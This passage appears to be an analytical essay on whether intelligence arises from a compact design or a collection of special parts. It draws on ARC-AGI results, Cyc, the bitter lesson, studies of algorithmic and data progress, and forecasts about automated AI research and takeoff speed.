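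There is some evidence that reasoning can be separated from knowledge. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects, but many of them can still do arithmetic. In language models, a lot of reasoning ability fits into a small network. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on worked solutions from its R1 model, which has 671 billion. The small model is less than 1/400 the size of R1, but it scored 83.9% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1.

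On a harder competition, though, the small model scored 28.9% and R1 scored 79.8%. One would also expect separating reasoning from knowledge to work best in mathematics, because a problem usually contains all the facts needed to solve it. But a doctor who sees a patient with a rash and a fever has to know which questions to ask. A program with a perfect medical library would face the same problem, because it has to recognise that a fact is relevant before it can look it up.

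Much of what people call reasoning is learned. Someone who studies statistics becomes better at judging evidence, and people have to learn how to prove something by contradiction. Chollet's library would contain methods like these as well as facts. The reasoning program might then be short mainly because the library contains most of the reasoning methods.

A design can stay compact with a separate library of knowledge if the system fills the library itself. The library is then learned content, like the weights of a language model. If people have to write the entries, the entries add to the complexity of the design. Douglas Lenat took this second approach with Cyc, which he began in 1984. Its staff eventually entered more than 20 million facts and rules. At 100 bits per entry, that is over two billion bits, more than three times the size of the functional genome, and Cyc never became generally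 intelligent.

Chollet's plan could end up somewhere in between. The four kinds of innate knowledge would probably start as handwritten functions, and the neural network that guides the search would need training data. A fair count would include the functions, the training code and any examples people make specially for the system. To find out how much the 10,000 lines do on their own, one could start the program with an almost empty library and see how much help it needs to fill it.

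### CompressARC

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) comes closest to testing the shortest-model principle. It describes CompressARC, a small neural network with 76,000 weights that learns only from the puzzle it is solving.

For each puzzle, the network starts with random weights and receives random numbers as input. It outputs a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing answer grid. The program estimates how many bits are needed to specify the input numbers and correct the errors in the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to this total, so the network can fill it in with any colours. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and inputs to reduce the total. After 2,000 rounds, or about 20 minutes on one graphics card, the program reads the answer from the network's output. The hope is that a short description of the known grids will also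 describe the missing one correctly.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its position. After 50 rounds, CompressARC had copied the lines. After 350, it gave the boxes on each side the right colours, but its output for the middle was uncertain. When it had finished, only four of the 18 groups of input numbers still contained information. They recorded where the lines were and which colour went with each direction, almost the same rule a person would give.

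CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. A standard image-processing network, also trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved 0.75%, so Liao and Gu's method makes a large difference. They conclude that compression may be another route to intelligence.

However, Liao and Gu also designed the network's layers specially for these puzzles. The layers treat a puzzle the same way if someone rotates it, flips it or swaps its colours, and they have built-in operations for shifting things by one cell and extending them across the grid. The network had no earlier training, but Liao and Gu used ARC's training puzzles to improve its layers. CompressARC solves 34.75% of those same puzzles.

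The description isn't as short as it seems either, because the total that the published algorithm minimises leaves out the weights. A puzzle with eight grids of 30 by 30 cells and ten colours takes about 24,000 bits to write out. Even at one bit each, the weights would take three times as many bits. CompressARC finds a short description of a puzzle for someone who already has the right weights, which is a weaker achievement than finding the shortest program.

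### Networks that revise their answers

Guan Wang and colleagues used a larger network, with 27 million weights, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). The model, known as HRM, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 examples. It consists of two small transformers, one of which updates its internal state more often than the other. Wang and colleagues justified this design by comparing it with the brain.

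ARC Prize, which runs the tests, investigated which parts mattered, and *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) summarises its findings. The two-speed hierarchy raised the score only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Most of the gain came from letting the model revise its answer, which raised the score from 19% to 39%. After each attempt, training corrects the network, and the network carries its internal state over to the next attempt.

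HRM's score also depended heavily on its training data. HRM trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on their answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those pairs alone, it still scored 31%, according to Liao and Gu. Three-quarters of its full score therefore came from training on the test puzzles' own examples. The network also learns a separate label for each puzzle (a "puzzle embedding"), so it has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle.

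Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified the design in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two transformers with a single two-layer network and drops the comparison with the brain. The network works with the question, its current answer and working notes, which are lists of numbers. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it runs this cycle three times per attempt. With up to 16 attempts per question, the network runs up to 336 times. The core of the method takes about thirty lines of code.

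On very hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM was far more accurate than HRM, and adding parts back made it worse.

| Version | Sudoku puzzles solved | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% | 5 million |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% | 10 million |
| TRM with four layers and fewer updates | 79.5% | 10 million |
| TRM with self-attention | 74.7% | 7 million |
| TRM with far fewer updates | 73.7% | 5 million |
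| TRM that learns only from the last updates | 56.5% | 5 million |
| HRM | 55.0% | 27 million |

This is evidence for simplicity, because the model did better without HRM's second network, biological theory or mathematical shortcut for training. The loop also substitutes computing time for program length, since running the same few million weights repeatedly gives the model the effective depth of a network with hundreds of layers.

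But the best design depended on the puzzle. Self-attention, which lets each part of the input draw on every other part, hurt performance on Sudoku, yet the version for ARC uses it. Developers also train a separate copy for each kind of puzzle. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, had to use one published version of HRM for Sudoku and another for mazes, and to fine-tune a third for ARC. None of these copies can read a sentence or play a game. A general intelligence would need to recognise what kind of problem it has and set itself up for it, but in these experiments people did both.

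Successors are even smaller. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one with 2 million weights, which also uses puzzle embeddings. It has built-in knowledge that swapping symbols doesn't change a puzzle, much as CompressARC treats colours as interchangeable. Such a network needs fewer weights partly because its designers have put some of the knowledge into the code.

### Comparison with large models

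The table lists the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little.

| System | Weights | Learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force rule search | none | nothing | 40% | – |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | the puzzle itself | 20% | – |
| HRM | 27 million | ARC puzzles | 40.3% | 5% |
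| TRM | 7 million | ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | undisclosed | internet-scale data | 87.5% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) | undisclosed | internet-scale data | 98.5% | 95.0% |

The first row weakens the case for treating the small networks' scores as evidence of a compact reasoner. The program in that row learns nothing and just tries combinations of rules, yet it did about as well as HRM and twice as well as CompressARC. So a score of 40% on these puzzles can come from a kludge as easily as from an elegant principle.

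When TRM appeared in October 2025, it beat some large models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their weights. That comparison is now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-2 is almost twelve times TRM's, by the figures in OpenAI's own announcement of September 2026. The most successful approach so far has been to use a short training program with an enormous amount of data, and nobody has shown that small networks such as TRM improve in the same way with more data.

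Chollet attributes the large models' success on ARC-AGI-2 to experience rather than greater intelligence. He thinks they mastered it much as they learned to write code, through reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. That may be partly true, but his own formula counts only experience that is relevant to the task. If a model has practised on thousands of puzzles and then meets a rule unlike any of them, the practice hardly adds to the formula's denominator, and a correct answer should count in the model's favour. How much credit the models deserve depends on how closely the practice puzzles resembled the test, which outsiders can't check.

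Large models seem to benefit from the same kind of repeated revision as TRM. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that thinks for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The report suggests treating such a chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language. If that is right, large models already do a loose form of program search, in which their weights both guide the search and store the knowledge.

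### The harness and ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small video games. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score measures how efficiently the player uses its actions compared with people. Chollet said the new test would better resist the special harnesses that had helped models on ARC-AGI-2, because the private games are very different from the public ones. The best model at release scored about 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

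GPT-6 Astra followed in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context (the text available to the model). ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

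Both runs used the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it. A game can take hundreds or thousands of actions, and a model that loses track of what it tried earlier will waste actions repeating it. Because the score measures efficiency, those wasted actions would lower it even if the model eventually won. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra failed at more than a third of the games.

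People who expect a kludge can fairly point out that one of the strongest models still needed an extra part designed by people. But a kludge would need many such parts, each for a different kind of problem. Context management is useful for any long task, and the same features served every game, including private ones that OpenAI's engineers hadn't seen. Context management also resembles Chollet's proposal, since it gives a reasoning system a separate, well-organised memory. Another possibility is that Astra had trained with OpenAI's context features, in which case the standard harness removed something it had learned to rely on.

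Researchers could distinguish these explanations by switching off the features one at a time and by giving other companies' models equivalent ones. If a single feature, such as a running summary of earlier moves, accounted for most of the 37 points in every game, the missing part would be small and general. If different games depended on different features, the missing part would look much more like a kludge.

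## One discovery or many parts: how progress has come

A design can be short and still take a long time to find. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger language model and more training text. The rule put too much of the budget into model size. In 2022 DeepMind researchers corrected it, finding that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The corrected rule fits on one line, but finding it took many expensive training runs.

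A long design can come together quickly if many people or machines work on it at once. Suppose a design has 100,000 parts and each takes an engineer a month to build. A thousand engineers would need more than eight years. A hundred thousand AI agents working at the same speed could finish in a month, if no part had to wait for another. So the history of AI shows how people find designs, but it is only indirect evidence about the length of the final design.

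### What would follow if intelligence were intelligible

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", guessed that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the breakthroughs coming before the project. Salamon and colleagues use his guess to introduce the idea of the intelligibility of intelligence. They call intelligence intelligible if efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and unintelligible if those algorithms have to be a collection of special cases.

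Salamon and colleagues expect that the more intelligible intelligence is, the more likely AGI is to come from a conceptual breakthrough, without much warning. Neuroscientists who understood why the brain works could help build a brain-inspired AI before anyone could emulate a whole brain. AIs smarter than people would have a large advantage in designing still better algorithms, so progress past the human level might be sudden. But people might also understand such designs well enough to show that they are safe. If intelligence is not very intelligible, Salamon and colleagues expect gradual progress, black-box technology, heuristics copied from the brain, and systems too complicated to prove safe.

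Language models fit neither set of forecasts. Their starting programs are short and people understand the training method, as the first set would suggest. But progress has depended heavily on added hardware, and the trained models are largely black boxes. Provably safe systems would therefore need more than a compact design.

Salamon and colleagues also looked for evidence in biology. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. That would be surprising if intelligence were a long list of special tricks, because no simple mutation could then add much to it, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it evolves fairly easily once an animal has neurons.

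Neither finding is very strong. The human study that Salamon and colleagues cite found a correlation of about 0.33, so brain size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The separate origins of complex learning show that evolution can reach it by several routes, but each route could still lead to a long design. Salamon and colleagues also mention evidence against intelligibility, such as how badly people do long mental arithmetic compared with seeing and navigating. They conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility, which seems about right for 2010.

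### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes a passage in which Hanson accepts that a small team could gain a decisive lead if one or two unanticipated insights were enough to create a far more capable general AI. He says their main disagreement is about how many key insights AGI needs and how lumpy they are.

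Hanson expects AI to progress through many small discoveries. He cites a large literature on economic and ecological innovation, in which most gains come from many small steps. He sees no sign that AI software is different, and has asked anyone who thinks it is to compile a dataset of software projects and show that a few of them account for unusually large and general gains.

Yudkowsky based his argument partly on the small evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans and on the prospect of an AI that improves its own design. In 2017 he found a new example in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It was also simpler, using one neural network instead of two and no human games.

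Hanson doubted that a few simple tools would be enough for nearly every task in the world economy, though he granted that neither view is easy to prove wrong. He had a point about Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. But since then, one training method has produced language models that can translate, program and answer medical questions, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted.

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of many technologies and found that large ones are rare. One exception is the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier bombs. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, the group found few jumps even among technologies based on simple ideas. This suggests that discovering a simple core of intelligence wouldn't necessarily cause a jump, but, as the page rightly adds, it isn't evidence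 against such a core. AI Impacts also sees some reason to suspect that many intellectual activities have a common core.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that key insights have played a relatively small part in AI's history. Because so many people are trying to build an extremely capable AI, he expects that someone will build a slightly worse one first. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

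One objection is that a nearly finished machine can be almost useless, like a car that lacks a single gear, so a machine with a thousand parts might jump in ability when someone adds the last one. Neither a sudden jump nor gradual progress would therefore prove whether the design is compact or a kludge.

### Cyc

Hanson admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by writing it down. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program EURISKO that AI systems learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He planned to have people enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and ask questions. The entries were statements in formal logic, such as that people can't be in two places at once.

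In the mid-1980s Lenat estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the late 2010s his team had written far more rules than that and spent well over 1,000 person-years. Cyc had some commercial uses, such as answering medical researchers' questions about patient records, but it never became able to learn mostly by reading.

If Cyc's two billion bits took 1,000 person-years to enter, each person contributed about two million bits a year. On the lower estimate, a large language model absorbs 4 × 10^11 bits from its training text. Entering that many bits at the same pace would take 200,000 person-years.

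Cyc's reasoning also grew into a kludge. A general method for proving statements was too slow with so many facts, so the team added special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. In a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus, Lenat said there were more than a thousand of them.

This is a serious failure of the plan to assemble common sense by hand, though a defender of the kludge view could reply that Cyc had the wrong parts. Much of what people know isn't in the form of statements. A cook can tell when onions are done without being able to state the rule. Cyc is therefore weak evidence about whether a different collection of parts would work, but it shows how much labor a collection takes when people have to write every entry.

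### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from such failures that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers like to build their own understanding into a system, which helps at first but later holds the system back. Someone else then overtakes that system by scaling up search or learning. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

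Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and recommended building in only the methods that can discover this complexity. In effect, he was recommending a short starting program that then learns a great deal.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people still contribute a lot. The convolutional networks that succeeded in computer vision have a built-in human insight that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also design the architectures and label the training images. In chess, Deep Blue searched some 200 million positions a second, but its designers had chosen or tuned by hand many of the roughly 8,000 features it used to judge those positions.

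Brooks is right that human ingenuity mattered, but the insight behind convolutional networks takes only a few lines of code. Deep Blue's features took much more to specify, and AlphaZero did without them twenty years later. Sutton's lesson holds up well in these cases. It may hold up less well where success is hard to measure, because search and learning both need a way to tell good results from bad ones, which all of his examples have.

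Language models seem to be the lesson's greatest success, but Sutton has doubts about them. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use enormous computing power but also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, human text will have played the same part as Deep Blue's features. The important difference from Cyc is that nobody had to write the text for the machine.

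### How much each innovation contributed

Sutton's argument is about which kind of method works best. To find out whether a few innovations or many account for the progress, researchers have to measure the gain from each one separately. They usually calculate how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one. If training the old way takes $C$ operations and the new way takes $C/f(C)$ for the same result, the gain is $f(C)$.

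In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible by removing them from a small transformer one at a time. Most made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an older type of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

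The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. If the avoidable part of the prediction error falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ for the LSTM and $C^{-b}$ for the transformer, then

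$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-a/b}.$$

Because $b$ is greater than $a$, the gain rose from 7.9 at one level of accuracy to 29 at a more demanding one. These curves were then extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
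| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total, so most of the progress in algorithms came in a few large steps. Neither made the design much longer, since a transformer can be defined in about forty lines.

The result also suggests why Hanson and Yudkowsky could both find support in the same history. A single discovery can produce gradual gains for years. Suppose the transformer's advantage grew tenfold over seven years only because companies used more computing. Measured efficiency would improve by 39% a year, although nobody had invented anything after the first year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

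The figures for 2023 rest on a large extrapolation, however. The researchers trained networks with at most 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the figures assume that the curves stay straight while computing grows more than 100,000-fold. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap, and nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as thoroughly as transformers. Even if the result is right, 3,360 is less than a sixth of 22,000. The researchers suggest that better data or many small innovations might explain the rest.

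The higher figure may be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the quality of a company's methods is partly hidden from outsiders and may influence how much computing it buys. If so, a statistical model can't cleanly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper and says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimates progress from published models, didn't have enough data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

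How many discoveries we count is partly a matter of convention. The transformer, introduced in 2017, combined attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, all of which other researchers had published in the three years before. Someone who counted these separately would find more discoveries, each of them smaller, but still only a handful.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test training data, which may matter more than most of the algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that people have credited algorithms with gains that came from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training recipes from different years with public text collections from different years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's (2019) to that of the open model OLMo 2 (2025). The earliest collection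 contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick out useful pages.

On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. But independent gains would multiply to about 44 times, while Patel and Han's estimate for both together, 1.57 times a year, comes to only 15 times over six years. The models were also small, trained with at most 10^19 operations, and careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to store more.

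They add that efficiency is probably the wrong way to judge the recipes. Many changes to models made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping the error signal from growing out of control. Such a change might improve efficiency very little in a small experiment and still be necessary for a large model.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with Karpathy's nanochat. Steven Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making better use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600.

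A few changes seem to account for most of the gain from algorithms, while the gain from data came from gradual improvements in collecting and filtering text. The progress in data looks more like Hanson's many small steps. But filtering rules are short, so most of those steps would add little to the length of a design.

### The leading models

A company with a decisive secret should be able to stay ahead with less computing than its rivals. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson looked for such secrets by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, depended on computing, release date and developer.

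Some developers do have secret methods that make them more efficient. Among the developers studied, the most efficient needed only 1/61 as much computing as small developers would need for the same performance. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period studied. But the computing used for the top models grew almost 5,000-fold, and computing explains 80–90% of their performance. Secret methods mattered more for smaller models. The major developers cut the computing needed for a modest score by a factor of 50.

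These percentages don't show that ideas were unimportant. If an idea works only at large scale, Mertens and colleagues' calculation attributes most of its benefit to computing. Nearly every model they studied uses the transformer, so the percentages don't include its contribution. Their result is better evidence that no company had a private discovery about as important as the transformer before March 2025.

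More recent scores support the same conclusion. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A secret breakthrough of the kind Yudkowsky described would probably have produced a jump and a lasting lead. But scores like these could result from many small inventions or from a few large ones that every company uses.

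A panellist at the World Science Festival gave more credit to added parts, claiming that most recent progress came from the harness. The panellist described the harness as classical symbolic AI, made of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 do show that the harness matters, but a Python interpreter, like the context management Astra used, is a general tool.

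### What automated research changes

If AI systems take over AI research, both kinds of design could arrive sooner. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But in September the company said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

The two findings are easy to reconcile. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and Claude now does 80% of that work without taking any of their time. Research then takes 60% as long as before, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if Claude wrote all the code instantly, the pace would only double, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

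Larger accelerations depend on how well research effort turns into better software. Economists who model this often assume that software efficiency is proportional to $R^{\,r}$, where $R$ is the total research effort so far. If $r$ is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency. If $r$ is above 1 and AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates because each round of improvement leads to a larger or faster one. Published estimates of $r$ fall both above and below 1.

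Epoch AI's newsletter explains why those estimates could be wrong in either direction. Many assume that software efficiency triples each year, while Ho's best guess is that it grows tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Faster progress from the same research effort would raise $r$. But if most of the gain came from running two old ideas on ever larger computers, research contributed less to it, and $r$ should be lower. Ho considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he did before looking into this, though he doesn't rule it out.

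Scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An innovation whose benefits grow with computing power may look unimpressive in a small test, and some that look good in small tests fail in large ones. A million automated researchers with too few chips could think of the next transformer without recognising it. The search for a compact design might therefore be held back more by a shortage of large experiments than by a shortage of ideas.

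Work on data could be easier to automate. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could reproduce many of the past improvements just by training models on different text and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

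The objection assumes something close to the kludge view, in which each job needs its own training material. If AGI has to be built that way, cheap AI labour matters a great deal, because agents could write training tasks and tests for thousands of jobs at once. Salamon and colleagues expected unintelligible designs to come gradually, but when they wrote, people had to add the parts themselves. Agents could add them faster, so a fast arrival of AGI would no longer be good evidence for a compact design.

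### Whether an insight is still missing

All of this progress has come within the current approach, which may not lead to AGI. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, one that would need little computing to go from a random start to AGI and wouldn't depend on human training data for its abilities. The subtitle of his essay *Foom & Doom 1* refers to a "brain in a box in a basement", a scenario where a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

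He supports part of this with the history of language models. Apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and amount of training text, he thinks better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. He infers that once people have the right approach, they quickly get close to the best it can do. If so, a new approach might become powerful without thousands of person-years of refinement.

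Byrnes doesn't think the analogy is very strong, and it doesn't indicate how long the discovery will take. Researchers published the LSTM in 1997 and the transformer 20 years later, in 2017. Refinement after 2017 was quick partly because large companies spent heavily on it, which a small team couldn't do.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs a whole collection of algorithmic ideas. He thinks evolution found them through a very rich search that tested each design by how well a mind grew from it. In his view, people have few such ideas, and the ones they have aren't impressive. He points out that language models need far more data than people do and perform poorly on truly new tasks, and that a person with the same knowledge could do much more with it.

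Demski agreed with much of this description but not with the conclusion. He noted that developers had already changed their methods twice when they needed to, by training chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and by training models to reason in 2024. Each change raised the limit on what a model could learn. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, so part of the need for data comes from how developers have chosen to train. But GPT-2 is a low standard, and nobody has shown that the same methods could match a current model with so little text.

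Someone at an earlier live debate had compared fixing the flaws of language models one by one to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a new problem always appears. Demski replied that researchers can keep trying indefinitely, since a failed experiment wastes only time and money, and that AI systems might soon be able to take over the work. This is a good answer to the claim that the missing parts make AGI impossible. It is less convincing as an argument that AGI is near, because finding a thousand missing ideas at one a month would take 83 years, and nobody knows how many are missing or how much AI would speed up the search.

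Some of the evidence in this exchange is old. Demski's example of a model that explained category theory well but failed on new questions dates from before he had tried reasoning models, and models have become much better at mathematics since. Benson-Tilsen's distinction between copying an idea and arriving at it independently is hard to test, because outsiders rarely know everything a model was trained on.

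Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) asks how new the next approach would have to be. He lists the landmarks that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and extended reasoning in 2024. AGI could branch off from language models at any of these points. A design that kept the transformer would need much less new work than one that kept only neural networks.

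This is a useful way to put the question, but the list is too short to predict the next landmark. It also leaves out backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight affects the error, which most histories would include. Several of the ideas were of little use when they first appeared. Reinforcement learning, for example, is decades old, but Millidge points out that it began to work for language models only when they could already solve some problems by chance, which gave the training something to reward. One of the ideas AGI needs could similarly have been in the literature for years but not work without better models or larger computers.
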